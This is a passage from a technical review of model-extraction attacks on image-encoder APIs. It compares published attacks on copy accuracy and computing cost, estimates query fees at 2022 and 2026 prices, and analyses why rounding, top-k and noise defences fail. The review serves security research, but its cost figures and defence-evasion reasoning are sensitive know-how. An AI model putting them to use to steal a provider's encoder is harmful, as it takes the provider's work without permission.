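A copy can beat its original on house numbers, even though the attacker learned about the target only from its outputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that house numbers resemble their surrogate images, which came from ImageNet, more than they resemble the targets' training images. The copy would then learn features that suit house numbers better.

Their own results make this hard to believe. In another test, they swapped the two collections, so that the target had trained on ImageNet and the surrogate images came from STL10. If house numbers are closer to ImageNet than to STL10, the copy should then do worse than the target. But its accuracy was again higher, at 108% of the target's.

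Wu and colleagues propose instead that the target fits its training images too closely, and that the copy does better on unfamiliar tasks because it has learned less about those images. This explanation also fits the results for weak targets. Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-34 to copy encoders of five other designs, from the old VGG19 to the compact ShuffleNet, with each design trained separately on three image collections. All 15 copies beat their originals on traffic signs. The most extreme case was a VGG19 trained on CIFAR10, which scored 26.88% while its copy scored 41.69%, or 155% of the original's accuracy.

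A copy can still have high accuracy relative to the target's when the queries closely resemble the task. Dziedzic and colleagues queried a CIFAR10 encoder with 5,000 pictures of house numbers, and their copy reached 72.7% accuracy on house numbers, compared with 65.1% for the target. The same copy reached 50.5% on CIFAR10, compared with 79.0% for the target.

Some of the surplus on house numbers may come from an unusually low target accuracy. The three groups each trained encoders on CIFAR10 and tested them on this task:

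| Group | Target accuracy | Stolen accuracy | SA/TA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59.63 | 77.04 | 129 |
| Dziedzic and colleagues (InfoNCE) | 65.1 | 69.6 | 107 |
| Wu and colleagues (RDA) | 73.78 | 73.74 | 100 |

Accuracy varies by 14 points among the targets but only seven among the copies, so the ratio between the two depends more on the target's accuracy than on the copy's. Liu and colleagues report the lowest target accuracy even though they used the most flexible classifier, which may have overfitted the target's vectors.

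A copy with a ratio far above 100% is not equivalent to the original, because two classifiers with such different accuracies must disagree on many images.

Ratios above 100% also distort averages. When Wu and colleagues copied a MobileNetV2 encoder, accuracy on house numbers rose from 27.54% for the target to 58.54% for the copy, a ratio of 212.56%. On traffic signs, accuracy fell from 33.88% to 24.00%, a ratio of 70.84%. The average ratio over all four tasks is 124%, which hides the loss of almost a third of the target's accuracy on traffic signs.

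### What an attacker can do without any queries

An attacker who has surrogate images can train an encoder on them directly instead of stealing one. Liu and colleagues tested this by running SimCLR on the same 2,500 ImageNet images that StolenEncoder used to copy the CIFAR10 encoder. The resulting encoder, trained without any queries to the target, reached 71.40% accuracy on traffic signs, which is 89% of the target's 80.67%. If a stolen encoder also reached 89% of the target's accuracy on this task, that would be no evidence that stealing had helped.

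A fairer measure is how much of the remaining gap the queries close. If $B$ is the accuracy of the encoder trained without queries, this share is

$$\frac{\mathrm{SA} - B}{\mathrm{TA} - B} = \frac{79.17 - 71.40}{80.67 - 71.40} \approx 0.84$$

With 1,500 pictures, $B$ was 66.42% and StolenEncoder reached 77.73%, closing 79% of the gap. The attack still works well by this measure, but in practice the 2,500 queries added less than eight points, which the 98% ratio doesn't show. Plain matching scored 51.50% with the same 2,500 queries, so an attacker who used it would have done 20 points better without querying the provider.

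A copy of a weak target can outperform the original and still be less accurate than the baseline encoder, which was trained without queries. The copy of VGG19 that reached 155% of its original's accuracy was 41.69% accurate, 30 points below the baseline.

Liu and colleagues report this baseline only for one small encoder and one task. Their other results happen to contain something close to it for CLIP, though they don't make the comparison. They queried CLIP with all 113,000 pictures in STL10. One of their small target encoders had trained on 105,000 of those same pictures, using SimCLR and no queries. The two did about equally well:

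| Downstream task | Encoder trained on STL10 | Copy of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.63 | 96.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.98 | 84.75 |
| SVHN | 56.97 | 71.27 |
| GTSRB | 74.97 | 74.50 |

The first encoder is a ResNet-18 that took 32 by 32 pixel images, while the copy of CLIP took 224 by 224 pixel images. Still, on three of the four tasks, the attacker gained nothing visible from CLIP. CLIP's advantage probably lies in tasks that need much broader knowledge, where an encoder trained on 105,000 images would do badly. These four tasks can't show whether the copy has any of that advantage.

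The same doubt applies to Clarifai, whose encoder wasn't worth stealing for classifying traffic signs, though the copy may be faithful. The paid service supported an accuracy of 61.00% and its copy 58.16%, both well below the 71.40% achieved with 2,500 pictures and no queries.

Limiting the attacker to 2,500 pictures is also artificial when there are no queries to pay for, since unlabelled pictures are free to download and the real limit is computing time. Without queries, accuracy rose by five points when the number of pictures increased from 1,500 to 2,500.

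### Copying from vectors and copying from labels

Dziedzic and colleagues tested whether encoders' richer outputs make them easier to copy than classifiers. They copied the same CIFAR10 encoder twice, once using the vectors it returned and once using only labels from a classifier built on it. The copy trained on vectors was 75.5% accurate on the CIFAR10 task, compared with 66.9% for the copy trained on labels.

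Two things could explain the gap. A vector contains more information than a label, and a classifier trained for one task discards whatever that task doesn't need. The second explains little of the 8.6-point gap on CIFAR10, because Dziedzic and colleagues tested the copy on the same task the classifier's labels were for. That gap is mostly due to the richer output. A label from ten classes holds at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so 9,000 labels hold at most about 30,000 bits. Two vectors of 512 numbers, at 32 bits per number, take up more space than that, although much of it is redundant.

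When Dziedzic and colleagues replaced the last layer of the copy trained on labels and trained the new layer on the correct labels for the task, its accuracy rose only from 65.6% to 66.9%. They had done the same for the copy trained on vectors, so a lack of correct labels doesn't explain why the copy trained on labels was less accurate.

The narrower task probably matters more elsewhere. On STL10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR10, the gap was again 8.6 points (64.6% against 56.0%). On house numbers it was 31.5 points (69.6% against 38.1%). A classifier that only has to distinguish frogs from trucks gives away very little about the shapes of digits. (It isn't certain that the labels in this last test came from the CIFAR10 classifier. The copy scored 32.1% on house numbers even before it got a new last layer, which would be surprising for a network that had only ever learned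 to name animals and vehicles.)

Probabilities contain more information than a label but still concern only one task. Sha and colleagues queried a CIFAR10 classifier with STL10 pictures and trained a copy on the ten probabilities it returned. The copy was 35.9% accurate, compared with 50.0% for one trained simply to match the encoder's vectors.

This comparison can't fully separate the two explanations, because ten probabilities are both fewer numbers than a vector and limited to one task. A cleaner test would use a fixed random projection to reduce each 512-number vector to ten numbers, then train a copy on those. The amount of output would be similar to a classifier's, but it wouldn't be restricted to one task. None of these papers includes such a test.

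### Transformers and other newer encoders

Most of the targets so far are ResNets, a design from 2015. Sha and colleagues also attacked three downloadable pre-trained encoders: MAE, CLIP and a vision transformer (ViT), which splits a picture into squares and learns how they relate. They report how closely copies made with Cont-Steal agree with the originals on CIFAR10.

| Surrogate images | ViT | MAE | CLIP |
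|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.967 | 0.712 | 0.889 |
| STL10 | 0.942 | 0.624 | 0.905 |
| SVHN | 0.944 | 0.548 | 0.893 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.696 | 0.501 | 0.598 |

The copies' accuracy is not reported, but it can't differ from the original's by more than the share of pictures on which the two classifiers disagree. The ViT's classifier was 89.6% accurate, so the copy made with STL10 images was at least 83.8% accurate. For CLIP, the original was 90.3% accurate and the copy at least 80.8%. For MAE, the original was 90.0% accurate, but the copy's lower bound is only 52.4%. So being large and modern does not protect encoders in general, though MAE is much harder to copy than the other two.

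Wu and colleagues tested two public third-party encoders that they had downloaded, because attacking a commercial service without permission might break the law. On CIFAR10, the ratio was 84.72% for the first encoder and 99.53% for the second. On CIFAR100, it was 107.59% for the first and 91.41% for the second. Of these experiments, only the 2022 attack on Clarifai targeted a service that was charging for its vectors.

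Raj and Varma (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, study classifiers built on large pre-trained encoders, or foundation models. They assume that a company adapts a public encoder to its own task and sells access to the resulting classifier, which returns only a label. The attacker sends the classifier 5,000 ImageNet pictures and trains a new last layer on a public ViT-L/16, a vision transformer with 303 million weights.

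When the company had used the same ViT-L/16 and also trained only the last layer, the results depended heavily on the task. For CIFAR10, the company's classifier was 97.61% accurate and the copy 94.53%, and the two agreed on 94.28% of images. The copy was much less accurate than the company's classifier for photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene (59.03% against 87.39%) and for objects in 256 classes (62.83% against 94.13%). One likely reason is that 5,000 labels provide only about 20 per class on average when there are 256 classes, compared with 500 for CIFAR10.

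Raj and Varma conclude that classifiers built on foundation models are easier to steal than those built on ResNets. For CIFAR10, agreement was 94.28% for the ViT-L/16 and 73.20% for a ResNet-18. But with only its last layer trained, the ResNet-18 classifier was 80.74% accurate, and a copy is unlikely to reproduce that many mistakes. When the company trained every layer instead, agreement on CIFAR10 was 93.96% for a ResNet-34 and 91.06% for a ViT-B/16, a smaller vision transformer. On the 256 classes of objects, agreement was 61.67% for a ResNet-101 and 56.98% for the ViT-B/16, though the transformer still had higher agreement on indoor scenes. The difference between the two families therefore depends a good deal on how the company trains its classifier.

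The attacker in these experiments starts with a public encoder, sometimes the same one the company used, and learns only the last layer from the outputs of the company's model, so the experiments don't test encoder theft. For a ViT-L/16 and ten classes, that layer has about 10,000 of the 303 million weights. The attacker also already has the encoder in the study's DINO and CLIP experiments.

No theft test appears to have been published on DINOv2 or DINOv3, Meta's newer self-supervised encoders, or on SigLIP, Google's successor to the CLIP approach. Wu and colleagues describe attacks designed for larger transformers as "largely unexplored". Such a test would be easy to run because the weights of all three are public, so a researcher could put one behind a simulated API.

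Public encoders of this quality also raise the standard a stolen one has to meet. In Raj and Varma's experiments, a linear layer on the free ViT-L/16 was 97.61% accurate on CIFAR10. The best copy that Dziedzic and colleagues made of their ImageNet encoder reached 80.0% on the same task, while the original reached 90.33%. An attacker today would have a reason to steal a private encoder only if it did something the free ones can't, and would naturally start the copy from a free encoder's weights, whereas Liu and colleagues started theirs from random weights.

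## How much cheaper is copying than training?

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, copying an encoder took roughly 1% to 2% of the computation used to train it, after two of the published training figures are adjusted to make them comparable. Query fees were low in 2022 and are lower now. Most of the attacks described so far would cost $100 or less in fees. It is less clear that stealing an encoder is worth even that much, because anyone can download good ones for free.

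The provider and the thief both need images and computing time, but only the thief pays query fees. None of the papers estimates the cost of the images. Unlabelled images are free to download, but collecting and cleaning hundreds of millions of them takes staff and storage. The papers also leave out the provider's salaries and failed experiments, so they understate what the provider spent.

### Computing time and images

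Liu and colleagues give the following figures for StolenEncoder. The times are added up across chips, so 10 chips running for an hour count as 10 hours.

| Target encoder | Training images | Training hours | Images for the copy | Copying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 12.50 | 2,500 | 0.12 |
| Food101 | 90,900 | 22.73 | 4,545 | 0.23 |
| STL10 | 105,000 | 26.27 | 5,250 | 0.28 |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | 1.3 million | 192 | 64,058 | 30.4 |
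| CLIP | 400 million (with captions) | 255,744 | 113,000 | 53.9 |

The first three rows are the most reliable, because Liu and colleagues trained and copied the encoders on the same model of graphics processor (GPU), a Quadro RTX 6000. Copying was 94 to 104 times faster than training, mostly because the copy trained on a twentieth of the images for a tenth of the epochs, and so processed 1/200 as many. The copy was a ResNet-34, which needs about twice as much computing per image as the ResNet-18 it imitated, so the expected speedup is about 100 times. An attacker who trained for three times as long would get a third of the speedup.

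The saving of more than 4,700 times implied by the CLIP row compares training one model with copying a much smaller one. The row's training figure is 255,744 GPU-hours (592 V100 GPUs running for 432 hours), and its copying figure is 53.9. OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP gives those 592 GPUs and 18 days for the largest ResNet in the CLIP family, which uses about 64 times as much computing as a ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues copied the ResNet-50 version. If training time is proportional to computing, that version took about 4,000 GPU-hours to train, about 74 times as long as copying it. Wu and colleagues repeat the 255,744 hours in their own comparison.

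The ImageNet figure, by contrast, is probably too low. Chen and colleagues, who developed SimCLR, report that 100 epochs of training took about 1.5 hours on 128 Google TPU v3 cores, or 192 core-hours. They trained their best encoders for 1,000 epochs, so full training probably took closer to 1,920 core-hours, or 63 times the copying time.

Both corrected ratios are approximate, because a TPU core, a V100 and a Quadro RTX 6000 do different amounts of computing in an hour. Wu and colleagues' attack, RDA, copied the ImageNet encoder in 10.8 hours and CLIP in 16.2 hours. These times are not directly comparable with StolenEncoder's much longer ones, because Wu and colleagues used a newer GPU, a smaller network for the copy and about half as many images for CLIP. When they ran the attacks side by side on 2,500 small images, RDA was the slowest, taking 10.65 minutes for 100 epochs compared with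 5.53 for StolenEncoder. Testing the copy after every epoch to find the best one took another 13.18 minutes.

### The Clarifai bill

Clarifai charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries when Liu and colleagues attacked it. They sent 5,000 images, which cost $16.

To measure the original's accuracy, they also had to send Clarifai every training and test image of their four downstream tasks:

| Task | Images | Fee |
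|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | $224.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 | $224.00 |
| SVHN | 99,289 | $317.72 |
| GTSRB | 51,839 | $165.88 |
| Total | 291,128 | $931.61 |

Liu and colleagues compare the $16 with this total, which they give as $931.60. The comparison shows how much a customer can save by copying the encoder instead of using it honestly. It doesn't measure the cost of training, which Clarifai hasn't published.

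The saving depends on how much the customer uses the service. Counting only fees, the theft costs $16 and breaks even after 5,000 images. A firm that needs vectors for all four tasks saves about $915, but one that classifies 1,000 pictures a month pays $3.20 a month and would take five months to recover the $16. The thief also has to run the copy on its own hardware, and the copy is slightly less accurate on three of the four tasks.

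At Clarifai's rate, the attacks on larger targets would have cost more. The 113,000 queries that Liu and colleagues used for CLIP would have cost $361.60. RDA used fewer images but queried ten versions of each, for a total of 600,000 queries, which would have cost $1,920.

### Cont-Steal's price table

Sha and colleagues compared the cost of training an image encoder with the cost of copying it using their attack, Cont-Steal. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with SimCLR took 20.01 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and cost $58.68 at Google's rental price at the time, $2.934 an hour. They put the cost of the attack at $11.83, with $1.83 for 0.62 hours of computing and $10 for queries. For encoders trained with three other methods, they give costs of $12.00 to $12.13 for the attack and $54.83 to $61.46 for training.

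The $10 figure is almost certainly too low. Sha and colleagues assume a price of $1 per 1,000 queries, based on Amazon's image-analysis service Rekognition, so $10 buys 10,000 queries. They don't state how many images this covers. But in their pseudocode, the attack queries the target again for every image in every epoch, and Wu and colleagues count the queries the same way. At 100 epochs, 10,000 queries would cover only 100 images.

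The training time is hard to reconcile with so few images. Each step of the attack uses a new answer from the encoder, so 10,000 queries in 0.62 hours would mean one small image every 0.22 seconds, which is extremely slow for an A100. When Wu and colleagues reran Cont-Steal, their machine processed 250,000 queries in 4.08 minutes. At that rate, 0.62 hours is enough for about 2.3 million queries.

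Sha and colleagues most likely counted each image once. The next table uses their price and their $1.83 computing cost but changes the number of queries.

| Assumption | Queries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 10,000 | $11.83 |
| 2,500 images for 100 epochs (the rerun by Wu and colleagues) | 250,000 | $251.83 |
| 10,000 images for 100 epochs | 1,000,000 | $1,001.83 |

By either corrected count, stealing this encoder costs several times the $58.68 it cost to train. Stealing and training cost the same at about 57,000 queries, or 570 images over 100 epochs.

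An attacker can avoid most of this cost by storing answers and reusing them. StolenEncoder needs one query per image, so its 2,500 queries would cost $2.50 at the same price. If the first copy works poorly, the attacker can train another with different settings on the stored answers without paying the provider again, whereas each new attempt with Cont-Steal requires paying for new queries.

The target in this comparison was also unusually cheap to train. Query fees depend on how many images the attacker sends, not on what the provider spent, so theft saves more when the target was expensive to train. At the same hourly price, the 4,000 GPU-hours estimated for CLIP would cost about $11,700. This somewhat overstates the training cost, because it prices hours on a V100 at the rate for an A100, a newer and faster GPU. Copying CLIP with StolenEncoder would cost about $158 for computing and $362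 for queries at Clarifai's rate. An attack on a small CIFAR10 encoder can save at most the $58.68 it cost to train.

### The same attacks at 2026 prices

Image embeddings have become much cheaper since 2022. Google Cloud charges $0.10 per 1,000 images for its multimodalembedding model. Voyage AI's *Pricing* lists a rate of $0.60 per billion pixels and a minimum charge of 50,000 pixels per image, so 1,000 small images cost $0.03. These products differ from Clarifai's, but in 2022 Clarifai charged about 32 times as much per image as Google does now, and about 107 times as much as Voyage does for small images.

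| Use | Queries | Clarifai, 2022 | Google, 2026 | Voyage, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StolenEncoder against Clarifai | 5,000 | $16.00 | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| StolenEncoder against CLIP | 113,000 | $361.60 | $11.30 | $3.39 |
| Cont-Steal, 2,500 images for 100 epochs | 250,000 | $800.00 | $25.00 | $7.50 |
| RDA against CLIP | 600,000 | $1,920.00 | $60.00 | $18.00 |
| Cont-Steal, 10,000 images for 100 epochs | 1,000,000 | $3,200.00 | $100.00 | $30.00 |
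| Honest use for the four downstream tasks | 291,128 | $931.61 | $29.11 | $8.73 |

The prices in the Voyage column are higher than a new customer would pay. Each account gets its first 150 billion pixels free, enough for 3 million small images, so all of these attacks would cost nothing.

Larger images cost more. Voyage charges $0.60 for 1,000 images of a million pixels each, 20 times its minimum price. An attacker who used RDA with 600,000 such images would submit 600 billion pixels and pay $270 after the free allowance. A copy trained only on small images may not reproduce how the original handles fine detail, so an attacker may need the larger ones.

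Google's newer model, Gemini Embedding 2, costs $0.45 per million image tokens, the units the model divides an image into. Google Cloud's price list doesn't say how many tokens this model uses per image. Other Google models on the list use 258 or 1,120, which would make the price $0.12 or $0.50 per 1,000 images.

Sending images in bulk can reduce the bill further. Google halves the price of Gemini Embedding 2 for batch requests. Voyage takes off a third, although its free allowance doesn't cover batch requests. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) promotes a separate way of sending requests for high-volume workloads. These companies therefore expect orders of a few hundred thousand queries from honest customers.

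This assumes that the attacks would work on the 2026 models with the same number of queries. Nobody has published a test of this, and a model trained on far more data than the 2022 encoders might take more queries to copy well. At Google's price, even ten times as many queries would cost no more than $1,000 for any attack in the table.

### When theft pays

Lower prices also weaken the motive for stealing. In 2022, copying Clarifai's encoder could save a customer with all four tasks about $915 in fees. Google's price for the same work is $29.11. If a copy took 53.9 hours of computing at $2.934 an hour and 113,000 queries at Google's price, it would cost about $169. The thief would have to process 1.7 million images to recover that, even if running the copy cost nothing.

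A thief who wants to open a rival service has a similar problem, since they would have to undercut a price of $0.10 or less per 1,000 images. Much of that price may cover the cost of running the model. Google Cloud also sells vectors from two open text encoders, multilingual-e5-small and multilingual-e5-large, whose weights anyone can download. Customers pay for these to avoid hosting the models themselves, and stolen weights would still need to be hosted.

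The bigger obstacle to profitable theft is the free alternative. In Liu and colleagues' own results, the freely downloadable CLIP encoder beats Clarifai's paid one on all four downstream tasks. The margin runs from 0.8 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST to 19.5 on traffic signs. Google's free ImageNet encoder also beats it on all four. A customer who downloaded CLIP would have avoided the whole $931.60, with no queries, no training and better accuracy than either Clarifai's encoder or the copy. (Clarifai's encoder might have done better on larger photographs.)

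Liu and colleagues accept that stealing the ImageNet and CLIP encoders has no practical point, since both are public. They did so to show that the method works on large encoders, which companies may keep private in future.

An attacker who trains an encoder on the surrogate images alone pays no query fees. Training on the 2,500 images used against the CIFAR10 encoder would take about 0.6 hours if training time is proportional to the number of images, compared with 0.12 hours for the theft. Stealing the encoder therefore saves about half an hour, worth about $1.50 at the price Sha and colleagues use, but the queries would cost $8 at Clarifai's rate. At this scale, stealing costs more than training, and the benefit is the stolen encoder's higher accuracy.

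### Encoders with no open substitute

Theft makes most sense when the provider has trained on images that nobody else can get. This might be true of an encoder for a rare kind of medical scan, or one trained on a manufacturer's photographs of faulty parts. A general encoder such as CLIP may have seen very few images of this kind, and buying computing power to train a rival would not help much without them.

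An encoder trained on medical scans may also be harder to steal. The published attacks use cheap, varied photographs, which worked well against encoders trained on everyday photographs. Nobody knows whether such photographs would also be enough to copy an encoder's ability to distinguish two kinds of tumour. If they aren't, the attacker needs medical scans too, and images could become the largest of the three costs, although they cost almost nothing in all of these experiments.

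Some attackers need a particular encoder, however good the free ones are, because they want to match vectors they have already stored or prepare adversarial examples against a specific product. The price of training a different encoder is irrelevant to them, and query fees at 2026 prices are unlikely to deter them.

### What falling training costs change

Cheaper computing reduces the cost of both training and copying but does not change query fees. If the hourly price of computing in Sha and colleagues' comparison fell by 90%, training their CIFAR10 encoder would cost $5.87. Stealing it with Cont-Steal would cost $10.18, even with their low count of 10,000 queries, so theft would cost more than training unless the provider also cut its fees.

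More efficient training methods would narrow the gap further, because they help people who train encoders but do little for those who only imitate stored vectors. They also make it easier for universities and smaller companies to train good encoders and release them. The money a thief saves by copying a general-purpose encoder is therefore likely to keep shrinking. This doesn't apply to an encoder whose value comes from private images, because cheaper chips don't make those images easier to obtain.

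## Why does altering the returned feature vectors often fail to stop theft?

A provider can change each feature vector slightly before returning it, hoping that a copy trained on the changed vectors will perform poorly. But paying customers get the same changed vectors. In most published tests, changes large enough to harm the copy harmed customers' results at least about as much, and other changes harmed only customers' results. The main exception is a change the provider calculates specifically to misdirect the copy's training, which harmed the copy more than customers' results in several tests.

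### Four ways to alter a vector

These perturbation defences come from earlier work on classifiers, where the provider alters the probabilities that its API returns. Liu and colleagues adapted three of them to image encoders, and Sha and colleagues, among others, tested random noise. The table shows what each defence would do to a vector of six numbers.

| Defence | Vector that the API returns |
|---|---|
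| None | (0.91, 0.04, 0.38, 0.00, 0.26, 0.13) |
| Top-k features, with k = 2 | (0.91, 0, 0.38, 0, 0, 0) |
| Rounding to one decimal | (0.9, 0.0, 0.4, 0.0, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Random noise | (0.96, −0.08, 0.46, 0.10, 0.23, 0.06) |
| Feature poisoning | (0.96, −0.01, 0.43, −0.05, 0.21, 0.18) |

Top-k keeps the k numbers in the feature vector that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Random noise adds a separate random amount to each number, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, whose standard deviation sets the typical size of the change. Feature poisoning also makes small changes to every number, but the provider chooses their directions to disrupt the training of a copy.

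### Top-k and rounding

Liu and colleagues tested these defences on their three small encoders, with traffic signs as the downstream task. The customer trained and tested a classifier on the altered vectors. The attacker ran an unmodified StolenEncoder on the altered vectors. Each cell gives the customer's accuracy and then the attacker's, in per cent.

| Defence | STL10 encoder | Food101 encoder | CIFAR10 encoder |
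|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.97 / 74.57 | 79.69 / 78.12 | 80.67 / 79.43 |
| Top 100 of 512 | 72.85 / 74.87 | 76.35 / 78.29 | 78.07 / 78.66 |
| Top 30 | 60.99 / 69.77 | 62.91 / 75.84 | 68.24 / 69.49 |
| Top 10 | 48.67 / 63.44 | 47.40 / 61.30 | 56.59 / 61.39 |
| Top 5 | 41.06 / 47.76 | 36.36 / 28.16 | 47.77 / 51.59 |
| Two decimals | 74.62 / 75.69 | 79.28 / 78.08 | 80.50 / 79.08 |
| One decimal | 66.25 / 75.10 | 70.13 / 78.73 | 72.87 / 77.05 |

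When the STL10 encoder returns only ten features, the customer loses 26 percentage points of accuracy and the thief loses 11. The thief does clearly worse than the customer in only one case, when the Food101 encoder returns just its top 5 features, and there the customer's accuracy has already fallen to 36%.

Rounding feature vectors to two decimals has little effect on customers or thieves. Rounding to one decimal hurts customers more than the thief: in Liu and colleagues' figures, customers lose 8 to 10 points, while the thief loses at most 2.4 and gains slightly on two of the three encoders. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the number of decimals makes little difference to either side. Wu and colleagues later found that rounding had little effect on the target encoder or on a copy made with RDA, which suggests that the damage to customers depends on how large the values in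 an encoder's feature vectors are.

A thief can do better than a customer who gets the same vectors, because the thief's copy of the encoder runs on the thief's own computer, where nothing rounds or truncates its output. Suppose four similar pictures have the values 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 for some feature. After rounding, the API returns 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 and 0.1. A copy that gives similar pictures similar vectors can't easily reproduce the jump in the middle, so it is likely to settle on values near 0.05, the true average, while the customer has to work with 0.0 or 0.1.

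Something similar probably happens with top-k. A feature close to the cut-off is kept for some pictures and set to zero for others that look much the same, and the copy learns a value in between. The copy can't recover a feature that the provider always sets to zero, which may be why the thief's accuracy also collapses when very few features remain.

### Random noise

Adding noise to the feature vectors can hurt customers more than the thief. Sha and colleagues tested this on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, using STL10 images for both the attacker's queries and the downstream task. At a noise level of 10, the customer's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 9.8%, no better than random guessing, while the accuracy of a copy made with Cont-Steal fell from 72.9% to 41.0%. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar test with RDA, using CIFAR10 as the downstream task.

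The explanation is that a copy can learn the average of many noisy answers, whereas a customer has to use each noisy answer as it comes. Write $t$ for the target's true vector, $n$ for the noise and $s$ for the copy's vector. If the noise has a mean of zero, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s - (t + n)\rVert^2 = \lVert s - t\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert n\rVert^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the copy. Noise therefore makes the attacker's loss look much worse, but the copy that minimises it is still the one that returns the true vector. (Cont-Steal compares only the directions of vectors. Gaussian noise pushes equally in every direction, so the average direction of the noisy vectors is also correct.)

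Suppose one feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. A customer who classifies a new picture by the sign of this feature is right only 69% of the time. Now suppose an attacker queries 100 similar pictures of cats and trains a copy on the noisy values. If the copy returns the same number for all of them, the loss is smallest when that number is the average of the 100 values. Averaging 100 independent errors shrinks their standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, from 2 to 0.2. The copy therefore returns something between about 0.6 and 1.4 for cats and almost never gets the sign wrong. Even ten similar pictures would give 94% accuracy.

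The customer's classifier also benefits from averaging during training, because it learns from many noisy vectors, but it has only one noisy vector to work with when the customer submits a new picture. The customer could query the picture 100 times and average the results, using slightly altered versions if the provider doesn't draw new noise each time, but this would multiply the bill by 100.

Small amounts of noise make little difference to customers or attackers, because a classifier averages across features. If 100 features each carry the same weak hint that a picture shows a cat, adding them up makes the hint ten times stronger relative to the noise. This is consistent with Dziedzic and colleagues' finding that a provider has to add a lot of noise before accuracy falls at all.

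### When averaging helps the thief less

Images in a real surrogate dataset vary, so a copied encoder that averages the noisy feature vectors of loosely similar images also blurs the differences between those images. A large network can also memorise the noisy vectors, in which case it averages very little. The attacker's advantage should therefore depend on how many vectors they collect for each image.

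The published tests fit this pattern. Cont-Steal collects 100 noisy answers per image over 100 epochs, and RDA normally collects ten. Both kept an advantage over the customer. Dziedzic and colleagues used a simpler attack, with 9,000 queries and a squared-error loss. Adding zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 4 lowered accuracy by similar amounts for the customer (from 66.7% to 63.1%) and the thief (from 66.3% to 63.4%).

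In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) added noise to the feature vectors returned by an encoder trained on ImageNet with SimSiam. Their attacker used 50,000 ImageNet queries and the InfoNCE loss. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changed accuracy by less than one point for both legitimate users and the attacker. The table shows the results for a standard deviation of 10.

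| Downstream task | Customer | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 90.41 → 65.11 | 65.20 → 36.32 |
| STL10 | 95.08 → 76.37 | 64.90 → 32.59 |
| SVHN | 75.47 → 33.23 | 63.10 → 20.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.22 → 65.83 | 88.50 → 74.94 |

Dubiński and colleagues conclude that static noise, which is the same amount for every user, harms customers and thieves equally. That is roughly true of the four tasks together, though the thief lost 14 points more than the customer on STL10 and 12 points fewer on Fashion-MNIST. So averaging doesn't guarantee the thief an advantage. But even where the thief lost more, the customer lost 19 points, and few people would pay for an encoder that much worse.

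The noise levels in different papers aren't comparable. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 reduced customers to guessing in one STL10 test but left them with 76% accuracy in another. The effect depends heavily on the magnitude of the vectors, and Dubiński and colleagues report that DINO's are about 1,000 times as large as SimSiam's. It may also matter whether the customer's classifier was trained on noisy or clean vectors. They also report that customers' accuracy falls to guessing at a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with 65% at a standard deviation of 10 unless the classifiers in the two tests were trained differently.

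### Optimised poisoning

A provider can avoid the averaging problem by making changes that don't cancel out. In the version of feature poisoning that Liu and colleagues tested, the provider first trains a stand-in for the attacker's copy, $f_s'$. For each query $x$, it then looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(f_t(x) + \delta,\, f_s'(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f_t(x) + \delta,\, f_s'(A(x))\big) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

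The provider maximises the same two distances that StolenEncoder tries to minimise. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the damage to customers by capping the Euclidean length of the change when $p = 2$, or the change to any single number in the feature vector when $p = \infty$.

If $d$ is Euclidean distance and we consider only the first term, the best change $\delta$ depends on the gap $r = f_t(x) - f_s'(x)$ between the true vector and the stand-in's. With $p = 2$, it is $\delta = \epsilon\, r / \lVert r \rVert$, which pushes the vector directly away from the stand-in's. With $p = \infty$, every number moves by the full $\epsilon$, up where $r$ is positive and down where it is negative. The last row of the example table follows this rule, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a stand-in that returned (0.85, 0.07, 0.33, 0.02, 0.30, 0.10). Similar pictures are likely to get similar changes, so a copy that averages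 over them may learn the error along with the vector.

A real provider has no access to the attacker's copy. Liu and colleagues therefore assume a "strong defender" who knows the attacker's distance measure, augmentations, value of $\lambda$ and other training settings, and uses all of them to train the stand-in on the provider's own images. This assumption deliberately favours the defender. A copy trained with a different loss might make different errors, and a change designed to magnify the stand-in's errors could then have much the same effect as random noise.

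Here are the results under that assumption, again with the customer's accuracy before the thief's:

| Limit on the change | STL10 encoder | Food101 encoder | CIFAR10 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 74.97 / 74.57 | 79.69 / 78.12 | 80.67 / 79.43 |
| Length 3 | 73.59 / 73.70 | 74.11 / 72.79 | 82.43 / 71.12 |
| Length 5 | 67.51 / 71.19 | 73.49 / 71.70 | 80.44 / 72.85 |
| Length 10 | 48.28 / 53.41 | 48.14 / 51.68 | 66.91 / 57.56 |
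| 0.03 per number | 64.60 / 65.59 | 69.59 / 69.93 | 74.18 / 71.25 |
| 0.05 per number | 60.26 / 56.73 | 64.43 / 58.24 | 70.75 / 56.52 |
| 0.1 per number | 49.60 / 42.65 | 49.49 / 42.07 | 56.92 / 40.27 |

Liu and colleagues judge the defence insufficient because it weakens the stolen encoder by weakening the target encoder too. Most results in the table fit that judgement, but two are more favourable to the defence than it suggests.

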